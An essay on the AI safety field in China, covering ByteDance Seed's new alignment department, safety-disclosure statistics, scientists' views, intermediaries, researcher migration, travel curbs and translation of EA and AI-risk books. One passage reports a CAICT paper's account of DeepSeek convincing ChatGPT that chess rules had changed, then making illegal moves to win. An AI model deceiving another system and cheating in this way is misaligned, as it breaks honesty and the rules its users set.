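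In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, the clearest evidence so far of frontier safety jobs at a Chinese company. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* ("ByteDance sets up AI safety and alignment department to guard against AI agent risks"). ByteDance moved its existing Responsible AI team into the department, along with some staff who had worked on chat models. Their work will include training models to behave safely, building protections, and preparing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

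Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first, as IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports from its recruitment post. That would be a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, but a large addition to the handful of full-time positions that Nick Corvino described in ChinaTalk that same month. Some of the ten may work outside China, since The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* gives the locations as Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose in California. Seed also promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its main model developers, which may matter more than the number of people if it keeps the promise.

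Chinese media called ByteDance's Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in the country to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. Other developers have mostly left this work to company-wide compliance teams, which makes it hard to count. Department names can also be misleading. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes another new unit at the company, which reportedly grew out of a data team and spends much of its time finding, cleaning and generating training data.

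The companies publish few results of safety tests. According to the Indian Express, the American research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and for nine of those 31, results were available by the day of release. The firm counted only results for a named model, such as tests of harmful output or resistance to jailbreaks, and excluded general assurances that a company had tested its models.

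SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. It acknowledged that the companies might have tested them privately, and some certainly did, if only to meet the official rules on content. The 3.6% therefore measures the companies' openness, and is weak evidence of how many safety staff they have or how good those staff are.

The figure may also exaggerate how secretive companies are about their important models. If SemiAnalysis counted every size and variant separately, a company that tested its largest model thoroughly and then released seven smaller versions without comment would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, which also release minor models with little documentation. It is harder to dismiss SemiAnalysis's other main finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all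 three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

### How these people came to the subject

The senior scientists' speeches and writings point to several routes besides EA by which AI safety reached China. Lao Mein's claim that the subject was almost nonexistent there outside the expatriate EA community suggests instead that it arrived through EA and stayed within it.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua is one of the founders of Chinese AI research and helped set up the university's AI group in 1978. His concern about AI grew out of the technical faults of neural networks, which he considers fragile and hard to explain or control. In a 2022 speech he said that people had once expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control while machines were still rudimentary. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products,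 so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. His argument does not depend on EA.

Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, then led AI research at the Chinese retailer JD.com. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, although he began speaking publicly about safety much later. His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance at the same pace, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He presented it soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published a similar graph. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that he may have borrowed from METR.

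CAICT came to the subject through cybersecurity. Its 2018 white paper on AI *anquan*, translated by DigiChina, covers flaws in networks and software, leaks of private data, biased training data and badly designed algorithms. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, opens by citing a meeting on AI that Xi Jinping chaired in 2018. Both papers come from a Chinese official tradition that would have existed without EA's influence.

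So the claim that AI safety entered China only through EA is false if AI safety includes robustness, trustworthiness and security. It is stronger for the narrower idea that a highly intelligent system might deceive people and take control. The 2021 article relied on Bostrom for much of this, and Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's book on alignment. Both writers have strongly influenced EA and been supported by people in it. But Chinese scientists could read the books for themselves, and Huang's article on the superbrain shows that he was interested in the question years before he co-wrote the paper based on Bostrom.

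Public statements are limited evidence of how someone came to a belief. Chinese scientists rarely contradict the Party in public, and conference speeches aren't meant to recount how the speaker's views developed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some experts speak about AI safety largely to be seen as among the world's farsighted scientists. This motive is most likely in people who took up the subject after 2023, when it had become respectable, and least likely in Huang.

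EA may have had more influence on younger researchers. Many of them follow English-language debates on X, and by early 2022 Concordia AI had organised a lecture series on alignment, with speakers including the prominent Western alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Some doctoral students who attended might now be writing papers in professors' laboratories with no visible connection to the movement, but there is no public record of how many.

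The scientists and Concordia AI's staff now work together on particular projects. In February 2026 Concordia AI and the Tsinghua centres that Xue and Fu lead were among the hosts of a workshop in Munich on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI. The professors would have their university posts without Concordia AI, but they might have received fewer invitations to events like this one abroad.

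## Expatriates, returnees and Chinese researchers abroad

Expatriates, returnees and diaspora members do much of the work needed to explain Chinese AI safety papers to people in San Francisco, and to tell people in Beijing what the San Francisco laboratories are worried about. A professor at Tsinghua can train students and publish papers on AI safety without help from abroad. These groups can reach different people, and they run different risks by speaking openly.

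### What each group can do

Expatriates are good at starting projects. The NYU Shanghai fellowship existed because a foreign student knew EA's introductory course and whom to ask for advice about running it. Expatriates also write for readers abroad. Nick Corvino could describe the shortage of safety jobs because he had lived in Beijing and met people who wanted them. Someone who lives between London and Beijing regrets, in an EA Forum post called *dorms for ai safety*, that China has no central hub for the field, despite Concordia AI, the Beijing institute and a body called OCASC. A person who had only lived in Beijing would have less reason to notice this, since the comparison is with London.

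Expatriates find it harder to get jobs inside Chinese institutions. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* warns that people without strong Chinese and a feel for the culture will struggle in most roles based in China. Citizenship matters most in work close to the government, which includes AI governance research at universities and think tanks, because the state backs most of them.

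Some returnees lead research institutions. Andrew Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and now leads an institute there, and Zhou Bowen, who used to work at IBM, runs Shanghai AI Lab. They can decide which projects get staff and computing power, while an expatriate who runs a reading group can't. But returnees who worked in the United States aren't necessarily experts on Western AI safety. When Yao moved, only a handful of people anywhere worked on the subject, so he presumably learned most of what he knows about it in Beijing. He is also only loosely a returnee, since he was born in Shanghai but grew up in Taiwan.

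Chinese people abroad can work inside Western laboratories. All 11 researchers Meta named as joining its Superintelligence Lab when it announced the lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Meta hired them to make AI more capable, not to work on safety, but Chinese safety researchers can take the same route. It can give them access that is very hard to get in Beijing, such as use of an American model before its release. Others work at universities and policy institutes, where they can criticise the Chinese government in print if they accept the possible consequences for visits home.

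### The shortage of intermediaries

In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (April 2023), Lao Mein blamed the absence of an AI safety field in China mainly on a lack of intermediaries between Western EA and Chinese technical circles. His best example was CSAGI, whose founder had been unable to navigate Western non-profit funding. Lao Mein wondered why Chinese people in EA had not funded it. He guessed that each side assumed the other would have got in touch if money were needed, in which case one person who knew both sides could have solved the problem by email.

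*AI Safety in China*, which Lao Mein posted a month later, is mostly about jobs and doesn't mention the missing intermediaries. In the comments, he argued that AI safety would remain a cool but easily forgotten idea for as long as nobody could make a career of it. An intermediary can bring a grant to a researcher who already wants to work on alignment, but can do little for a graduate who would have to give up a salary to pursue an interest.

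Intermediaries were scarce, but Concordia AI was already working as one. By his own count the field had only 10 to 20 jobs, so two or three good intermediaries might have been enough.

By 2026 people were complaining of a different gap, the lack of a figure in AI diplomacy like Henry Kissinger "with standing on both sides". Alvin Wang Graylin, who now writes for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, heard this repeatedly at that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

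Lao Mein wanted people who understood both worlds, while Graylin's contacts wanted someone both governments would believe. Studying a language can't give a person that credibility. Concordia AI's staff can explain a Chinese standard to OpenAI, but they can't promise that the Chinese government will enforce it.

### How becoming a China specialist became career advice

In 2018, five years before Lao Mein noticed the gap, Todd and Tse wrote a guide for the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours that added "China specialist" to its list of priority careers. They argued that China mattered to nearly every problem effective altruists cared about, including AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. But EA organisations struggled to find anyone who understood both China and the movement, or who knew the relevant Chinese experts. The path suited people who were interested in China and were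 better at the humanities than at mathematics.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours thought that EA needed at least 10 people with good knowledge of China within a few years, meaning at least three years of living there or studying the relevant subjects. Its example breakdown adds up to only nine, with four people working on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else. Getting 10 might take 30 or more people seriously trying the path and a network of over 100 around them.

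It also mentioned a WeChat group of about 100 people for the Chinese-speaking EA community, and local meetups in Beijing and Shanghai. So the mainland had some organised EA activity before the better-documented groups of 2022.

Brian Tse became a good example of what he and Benjamin Todd had recommended. In 2018 they knew of no Chinese organisation that explicitly worked on long-term AI safety, and within about two years Tse had founded one.

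80,000 Hours later published a separate guide to AI, *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), and has since updated it. The current version suggests nine Chinese companies, six academic laboratories and eight think tanks or university institutes as possible employers. They include DeepSeek, Huawei and the Beijing institute that Zeng Yi leads. Nobody could have written such a list in 2018, although the guide does not claim that these places have safety vacancies.

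The advice has become more cautious. 80,000 Hours labels the AI path "Sometimes recommended", while the older, more general guide is still labelled "Recommended". 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who takes the AI path to have little effect, because several conditions must hold at once. The person must be in a position to influence an important decision and have the judgement to influence it well. AI must also be as consequential as it now seems, and the coordination problem must be solvable but unlikely to be solved anyway. The case for trying is that the few people for whom all of this holds could have a very large effect.

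Someone who joins a Chinese AI company to work on safety may also do harm if they end up mainly helping it build more powerful models faster. A job at a company under American trade restrictions, such as Huawei or Z.ai, could make it harder to get a US security clearance or collaborate with American partners later.

The guide gives a very rough estimate that "around 100" people were already doing this work as of 2021. It assumes that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of them work on coordination between China and the West, which gives a total below 100 rather than around 100. Both inputs are guesses, and many of these people probably live in Washington or London.

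### From a speech in Shanghai to readers abroad

In one example of these connections, Kristy Loke explained Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in English. Loke studies Chinese AI governance as a research fellow with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One of Xi's four main points about China's contribution to global AI was that countries should be more aware of the risks and keep AI safe and controllable. The Asia Society published Loke's brief with those of Graylin and Paul Triolo, another analyst, partly because AI governance might come up at a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump planned for 24 September.

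For people who work on AI safety, the most important part of Loke's brief may be its comment on Xi's division of AI risks into internal and external ones. Loke says this division overlaps with Western worries about misaligned or uncontrollable systems on the one hand and misuse on the other, though the wording differs. A reader who knew only the Chinese text or only the Western debate would probably have missed the connection.

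The reading is plausible, but Xi's speechwriters may have based the phrase on TC260's earlier safety framework, which separated risks in the technology from risks in its use. The first category includes ordinary faults such as biased or unreliable output. Intermediaries constantly have to make judgements like this, and most of their readers cannot check them.

Triolo and Graylin attended the same conference and came away with different impressions. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thought China had largely settled whether frontier AI needed dedicated safety institutions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as control over information. He found that Chinese laboratories gave little thought to losing control of AI, although some safety institutions were giving it more attention.

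Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because they seem to have paid attention to different people. Triolo wrote mostly about the institutes that evaluate models and study their risks, while Graylin relied more on developers and people close to government. Graylin advised against proposals built around loss of control and recommended joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse. An American official preparing for the summit who had read only Triolo might well have tried both approaches.

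Concordia AI briefed OpenAI in person in October 2026, and OpenAI's staff could ask about anything the written summaries had left unclear. Kwan Yee Ng's contribution to the International AI Safety Report reaches far more people, but more slowly. It is hard to tell whether any of this changes what a laboratory does, because companies seldom say why they adopted a safety measure, and a briefing on China would be one influence among many.

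### Where Chinese AI researchers live

The best figures on where Chinese researchers live cover AI in general. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced some of the researchers in MacroPolo's first sample six years later. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an updated study of the careers of everyone who wrote DeepSeek's main papers.

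| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | Authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022 | The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019 | 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to China and 3 elsewhere |
| Hoover Institution | 356 authors of seven DeepSeek papers, 271 with known affiliations | 145 of the 271 had only ever been at Chinese institutions |

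MacroPolo, like Sheehan and Zhuang, treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it means that someone who left Shanghai at 18 to study in Michigan counts as American.

More of these researchers now seem to stay in China from the start. In 2019, 37% of those with a Chinese first degree worked or studied there. MacroPolo's second study gave no matching figure for 2022, but its published shares allow an estimate. Chinese institutions had 28% of all researchers in the 2022 sample, and people of Chinese origin made up 47%. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution was of Chinese origin, about 60% of the Chinese-origin researchers were in China (28 ÷ 47). The same calculation for 2019 gives 38% (11 ÷ 29), close to the reported 37%, so the method seems sound.

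The United States still has many Chinese AI researchers, because their total number has grown so much. In 2019, 27% of the top researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China. By 2022 the share was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the share at 35.7% for 2025 in an article for ChinaTalk. The last two figures are too close to show a decline, especially if the methods differ.

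Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of their sample of 100 still there, of whom 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The sample is small, so if it represents a larger group, the share of that group who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%. The researchers were also already successful by 2019, so the result may not hold for a student who arrived in 2024.

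Few returned, but several of those who did now have considerable influence. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Five professors can train dozens of doctoral students, so a few returnees could make a real difference to a field as small as AI safety.

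The Hoover figures seem to contradict this picture. Among the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, had found in April 2025 that most DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. It concluded that American institutions were training people who then left.

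The conflict comes mostly from how the studies chose their subjects. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, and 900 stay while 100 go home. A Chinese company hires 20 of those who went home and writes papers with 5 of those who stayed. A study of the company's papers would find that 80% of the American-trained authors lived in China, although only 10% of the original group did. People who write DeepSeek papers are likewise more likely than other Chinese researchers to live in China, so the Hoover data, though good evidence about who built DeepSeek, are poor evidence about how many Chinese researchers leave the United States.

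The more useful Hoover result for AI safety is that 145 authors had no recorded career outside China. They made up 53.5% of those with known affiliations, and another 85 had no known affiliation. If a Chinese company can reach the frontier of AI with a team like this, Chinese universities can presumably train safety researchers without sending them abroad.

These figures cover AI in general and may be too high or too low for safety. Concordia AI counts only safety work, but it counts papers and groups and does not follow people's careers. China has few full-time safety jobs, so researchers who want one have more reason than others to stay in California or London. But Western safety organisations recruit partly through EA and LessWrong, where few people from the mainland are visible, so the diaspora may make up a smaller share of safety researchers than of AI researchers as a whole. Anyone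 with Concordia AI's list of papers could get a better answer by looking up the authors' past and present employers, as the Hoover researchers did for DeepSeek.

Pay and computing power also keep people abroad. Qian says that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that a shortage of chips leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. In 2023 Lao Mein guessed that star researchers in China earned 50 to 100 per cent of what their American counterparts did. He may have been wrong, or the gap may have widened as American companies competed for staff. Either way, a safety researcher who returns to China today probably takes a large pay cut.

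### Travel, visas and suspicion

The Chinese government has made it harder for some AI researchers to leave the country. In May 2026 *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described a requirement for some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Similar rules had long applied to prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists, but extending them to private companies was unusual.

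The restrictions expanded that September. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report, the Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

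Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the approval rule covered. Its two reports do not mention safety researchers. Concordia AI's delegation reached San Francisco a few weeks after the September changes, so at least some people in the field can still travel. The rules are more likely to affect safety staff at the leading companies and people who work on both safety and capabilities, because the state values their knowledge of how to build models.

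As returnees who become intermediaries rise in a Chinese laboratory, they become more useful to foreigners who want to understand it, but also more likely to need permission to meet those foreigners abroad. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A young safety researcher who leaves for that reason may hesitate to come back, even for a conference.

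Obstacles on the American side are older. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays for Chinese students from 2018, and talk of banning Chinese students altogether. The US government also indicted several Chinese researchers in well-publicised cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified themselves as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. Travel is also harder because the number of daily flights between the two countries was still below 30% of its pre-pandemic level in December 2025.

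Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI. China has tried to attract foreign scientists and engineers with its K visa, launched in October 2025, which offers longer and more flexible stays. The visa could bring in some expatriates, but it would not help Chinese researchers who cannot get a US visa to attend a workshop in Berkeley.

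The experience abroad that makes someone a good intermediary can also keep them out of the government jobs where it would be most useful. 80,000 Hours cites a suggestion by Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get a US security clearance. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify a person from some public-sector jobs, such as certain police posts.

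### How far to rely on outsiders

Outsiders bring skills that take years to acquire. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2018 that a native English speaker could learn to hold a conversation in Chinese in 6 to 18 months of full-time study, but would need at least several years to learn the written Chinese used in business. People who already know both languages well are hard to replace. Some also know staff at Western laboratories and funders personally, and can help Chinese researchers get a reply from them.

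Foreigners and diaspora members can also speak more freely than most residents. Graylin could write that Chinese regulators care more about content than about catastrophes, which a Beijing organisation might not risk saying. Both groups still have reasons to be careful, particularly if they need visas or have relatives in China.

In the comments on his second post, Lao Mein wrote that rational arguments could influence Beijing, but mostly if they came from Chinese experts. Another reader asked why China's leaders couldn't judge for themselves a case that fits into a ten-minute talk. Lao Mein replied that no sane politician would distrust his own experts because of what he called online hysteria. That seems true of governments in general, so a speech by Yao or Zeng in Beijing may do more to persuade the government than many visits by Western researchers.

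A commenter who had done business in China said that in his experience, emotional appeals from Western intellectuals persuaded few people there, but officials were happy to discuss technical arguments about side effects and complex systems. If he is right, officials may still listen to a foreigner who can explain an experiment.

Turnover is a more practical weakness. Expatriates go home and students change campus, whereas a Chinese professor with a permanent post may stay for thirty years. The Shanghai fellowship lost its organisers through such departures.

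Political trouble can also cut off a whole institution. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. China barred those it sanctioned from visiting or doing business there. An AI safety programme that depended on such an institute for its teachers or foreign contacts would have had to replace them immediately. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that getting on a Chinese blacklist would be nearly irreversible for an organisation. Chinese members also bear more of the risk than foreign organisers do, because they usually cannot leave the country after a mistake.

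If every expatriate left, the 28 research groups would go on publishing. Independent organisations and student groups would struggle more, since they rely on foreign contacts for advice, visitors and sometimes leaders. People in Washington and San Francisco would also find it harder to learn what the research groups had published and how seriously to take it.

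## How much of the Chinese-language discussion is translated

Lao Mein complained in 2023 that people on the Chinese EA and AI safety forums were "just repeating/translating" Western ideas. He may well have been right about those forums, although he gave no count. Elsewhere, Chinese scientists, officials and engineers have written about the dangers of AI since at least 2015, often in response to Western ideas but without simply copying them.

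### Four kinds of text

Chinese texts vary in how much they owe to foreign work. Some are direct translations, such as *AI新生*, the Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Others summarise foreign ideas. For example, the 2021 article on AGI that Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen co-wrote sets out Nick Bostrom's methods for giving a machine acceptable motives.

An adaptation adds local evidence to foreign material, as in a 2025 research report from CAICT, the state academy that tests AI models. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, translated part of it in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report uses German research on jailbreaks, an international list of security flaws in language models, and Stanford University's AI Index. It adds a figure from Jinri Toutiao, a Chinese news platform that said it had blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality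 AI-generated content. The report treats such content as pollution of the information that society relies on.

Most texts combine original writing with translation. In his 2015 article on the "superbrain", for example, Huang argued from trends in computing that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass the human brain. The argument was his own, but he ended with a line from the British computing pioneer Alan Turing, which he translated into Classical Chinese.

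Summaries and adaptations can contain errors that readers won't notice. The CAICT paper describes a game of *xiangqi*, or Chinese chess, in which DeepSeek convinced ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. Ding thinks *xiangqi* is a mistake, and an American chess channel on YouTube did cover the match. The Chinese for international chess is *guoji xiangqi*, so somebody may have dropped the word *guoji* ("international"). Confusing the two games would hardly matter here, but a similar slip in a technical term could change an argument.

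### What exists in Chinese

The main books on AI risk reached Chinese readers fairly quickly. Zhang Tiwei and Zhang Yuqing's translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2015, a year after the English edition. Wang Jieshu's translation of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, followed in 2018, and Zhang Yi's translation of *Human Compatible* in 2020. By August 2022 there was also a Chinese edition of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. According to gpcn, the growing group of people who worked on both China and EA's priorities had helped support the last two translations.

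EA has had a book-length introduction in Chinese since 2019, when a mainland publisher brought out Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*. Shorter texts are harder to trace. LessWrong's *Translations Into Other Languages* lists projects in nine languages, including Slovak and Indonesian, but not Chinese. Volunteers last updated the list in February 2023, and it omits at least one Chinese project that existed by then.

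That project was a translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan novel in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. The novel has 122 chapters and over 660,000 words, and it brought many people to LessWrong. A Chinese fan site for it was online by January 2023. Three months later, Lao Mein wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that he had seen somebody propose a Chinese translation as a "moonshot idea". He begged readers never to translate it, apparently unaware that a translation already existed.

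He objected that the book would be deeply embarrassing in a Chinese context, for reasons he could not explain to outsiders. One commenter argued, more usefully, that a strange novel attracts some people and puts off others. That may be worthwhile in America, where many programmers also like fan fiction, but if few Chinese programmers do, the book would mostly put off the people AI safety needs. Russia seems to be more like America in this respect. In 2018 over 7,000 people there paid towards a printed edition, and the organisers produced about 21,000 copies. The Chinese version's readership is unknown.

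Course materials seem to have come mostly from abroad. The Shanghai fellowship used EA's standard introductory programme, and Concordia AI's early lectures on alignment featured Western researchers. The anonymous project on Manifund may be an exception, since it offers localised articles and also trains Chinese students and professionals.

WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, are the hardest places to survey. Foreign search engines find few WeChat articles, and both authors and censors delete posts. The Manifund organisers publish on Chinese platforms but won't say in English which ones. The forum posts that Lao Mein disliked may therefore have been easier for English speakers to find than better writing by others in the same community.

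### Todd's case against hurried translation

EA advisers discouraged some translation. Benjamin Todd made the fullest case in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018). He spoke basic Chinese, had lived in China for almost a year, and had spent the previous year researching how EA might develop there.

Todd's main premise was that first versions are hard to undo, because websites and articles stay online and people rarely revise a first impression. His example was his own organisation, 80,000 Hours. Many readers still thought it was mostly about earning money to give away, although it had said many times that this usually wasn't the best option. Todd thought the danger was especially high in China, because the government might also censor EA.

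Key terms were also hard to translate well into Chinese. Todd said the term then in use for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible term for existential risk, 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese name of the video game series *Resident Evil*.

He also argued that writing for a mass audience spreads complicated ideas badly. In a conversation, a speaker notices when the listener has misunderstood, but an article can mislead thousands of people before its author finds out. Some of the English material was also out of date. He thought *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to EA, focused too much on charity and global health.

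Finally, Todd thought a few committed people were worth more than a large audience. In his example, someone who gives 20% of their income, and gives it ten times as effectively, has 100 times the impact of a casual supporter who gives 2%. He made up the numbers, but the reasoning applies particularly to China, where EA had very few people who understood both the ideas and the country.

Todd concluded that EA should find such people through personal contact and let them start something new. These people should ask what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. Once they had a community of about 100, they could start testing written materials on its members, and should publish only after a lot of testing.

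### Replies to Todd

The first reply pointed out that most of this is an argument against publicity. A group of ten people in Chengdu might want something to read in Chinese without wanting to put it in a newspaper. Todd answered that people could in principle translate texts and keep them within a small group, but in practice they published them widely.

The complaint about outdated books is weak in a similar way, because EA's views change every few years and the improved text would soon need replacing too. 80,000 Hours' page *Translations of our content* warns that volunteers' translations may not include its latest updates. That is a good reason to put a date on a translation, but not to wait for a final version, since there won't be one.

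Evidence from Europe was mixed. Someone from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. The foundation had struggled to correct the idea that EA was only about donating, and German journalists kept returning to Singer's views on infanticide. A founder of the Czech group thought from his experience that waiting might not be worthwhile, and that a few translated articles could help people find the group. But many Czech members already knew the English material well, and he agreed that China was a much harder case.

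Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly supported Todd but raised a problem that the Europeans had missed. Missionary friends had told Wang that about ten years earlier the Chinese police watched their religious activities closely and sometimes harassed them, and that meetings stayed below 20 people. If officials treated EA the same way, personal outreach might be riskier in China than publishing an article. The Shanghai fellowship's later trouble with its university's club committee is consistent with this worry, although a student club is a much milder case than a foreign mission.

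Wang also wondered whether the first members would need translations, since they would probably be elite students and urban professionals who read English. A commenter on an early LessWrong thread, *Is there a Russian version of SIAI?*, made the same assumption about Chinese intellectuals "worth reaching". The assumption is probably true of AI researchers, who read English papers every day. Following a fast conversation is harder than reading, though, and in another comment Wang described missing whole sentences in English while trying to remember the meaning of one uncommon word.

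Todd later thought he might have been too negative about culturally similar countries, and wished he had said more clearly that expanding into new languages was important. He still favoured building a capable team of native speakers first, but would then invest heavily in it. He gave the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example.

### Whether the caution delayed Chinese material

Some critics think Todd did lasting damage. A commenter on the EA Forum sarcastically called him the community's most influential China expert and blamed his caution for delaying most Chinese translation "for many years". A donor on Manifund wrote that one speculative, outdated post seemed to have held back community building in China. The donor found the post mildly insulting because it treated Chinese people as an audience to be won over with the right words, when EA should have been talking with them.

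Todd had some influence. gpcn was still advising against broad outreach in 2022, and Todd said that people often asked him about the post. But at least three of the books above came out in Chinese after he wrote it, and in August 2022 Open Philanthropy advertised for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and EA.

So the complaint is most plausible for short introductions to EA. The likely translators were volunteers who respected 80,000 Hours and might have waited for its approval, while commercial publishers had no reason to seek it. The volunteers also faced other obstacles, since China had few groups to read their work and officials who distrusted foreign movements.

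The organisers of the anonymous project say they arrived separately at Todd's idea of a local movement that takes only its inspiration from EA. The donor who found Todd's post insulting was therefore supporting people who agreed with its main recommendation. The organisers' agreement with Todd is some evidence that local writing is a good idea, but it is not fully independent, because they had attended several EA conferences and were asking EA donors for money.

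Producing local writing is also harder than adding the names of Chinese thinkers. Todd suggested replacing quotes from Singer with quotes from Mozi, a philosopher of about 400 BC who taught equal concern for everyone. A commenter on Lao Mein's post used GPT-4 to list Chinese thinkers who might make rationality more appealing, and the list included Mozi. On the EA Forum, someone wrote in Chinese that EA's philosophers rarely cited ancient Asian texts, promised to start reading Mozi, and asked what else to read.

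Cath Wang replied, also in Chinese, that the books and theories she had come across did all seem Westernised, but she did not share the enthusiasm for Mozi. She saw him as a political thinker who mattered for his objections to Confucianism, and said that Confucian culture still limited how most people thought. In her view, Chinese people looked after their own families and seldom considered how to help strangers effectively. She recommended modern writers such as Lu Xun and Yu Hua, saying their social criticism would teach a foreigner more about China.

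### Original writing by scientists

The clearest original writing comes from people outside EA. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese texts from Chinese platforms, including many speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The scientists were therefore probably not speaking mainly to reassure foreigners.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua divides the history of AI into three generations. The first used explicit rules and was too rigid. The second learns from data but is fragile and hard to explain. He hopes a third will combine knowledge with data and solve these safety problems. He also thinks intelligence and control conflict to some degree, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent.

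Huang signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether pursuing both capability and safety was a contradiction, he answered that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the right response is a stronger shield. The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun* (矛盾), consists of the characters for "spear" and "shield", so the answer works much better in Chinese than in English and can hardly be a translation.

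Some Chinese work is written in English, so a count of Chinese-language texts would miss it. One example is the paper from Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai that presents the AI-45° Law. The paper sorts safety methods into three levels on a "causal ladder", an idea adapted from the American computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### A magazine interview and a post from DeepSeek

Magazines and blogs reach far more people than these scientists' papers. The interview on AI safety that a commenter mentioned under Lao Mein's first post appeared in Sanlian Life Week, a well-known Chinese magazine, in spring 2023. The interviewee said it drew over 100,000 views and only positive comments. The true count could be much higher, because WeChat shows every total above that level as "100,000+". The comments are weaker evidence, because WeChat publishers can choose which comments appear.

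Todd thought mass media brought in few committed people, so he would have expected few readers to get in touch. But the interview doesn't seem to have done harm, and the field was so small that even a few interested strangers were worth having.

A WeChat post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, was much angrier. It went viral in September 2026, and ChinaTalk translated parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips calculate efficiently, and he expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year. After spending years perfecting a skill he loved, he would then have to become a sort of "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents.

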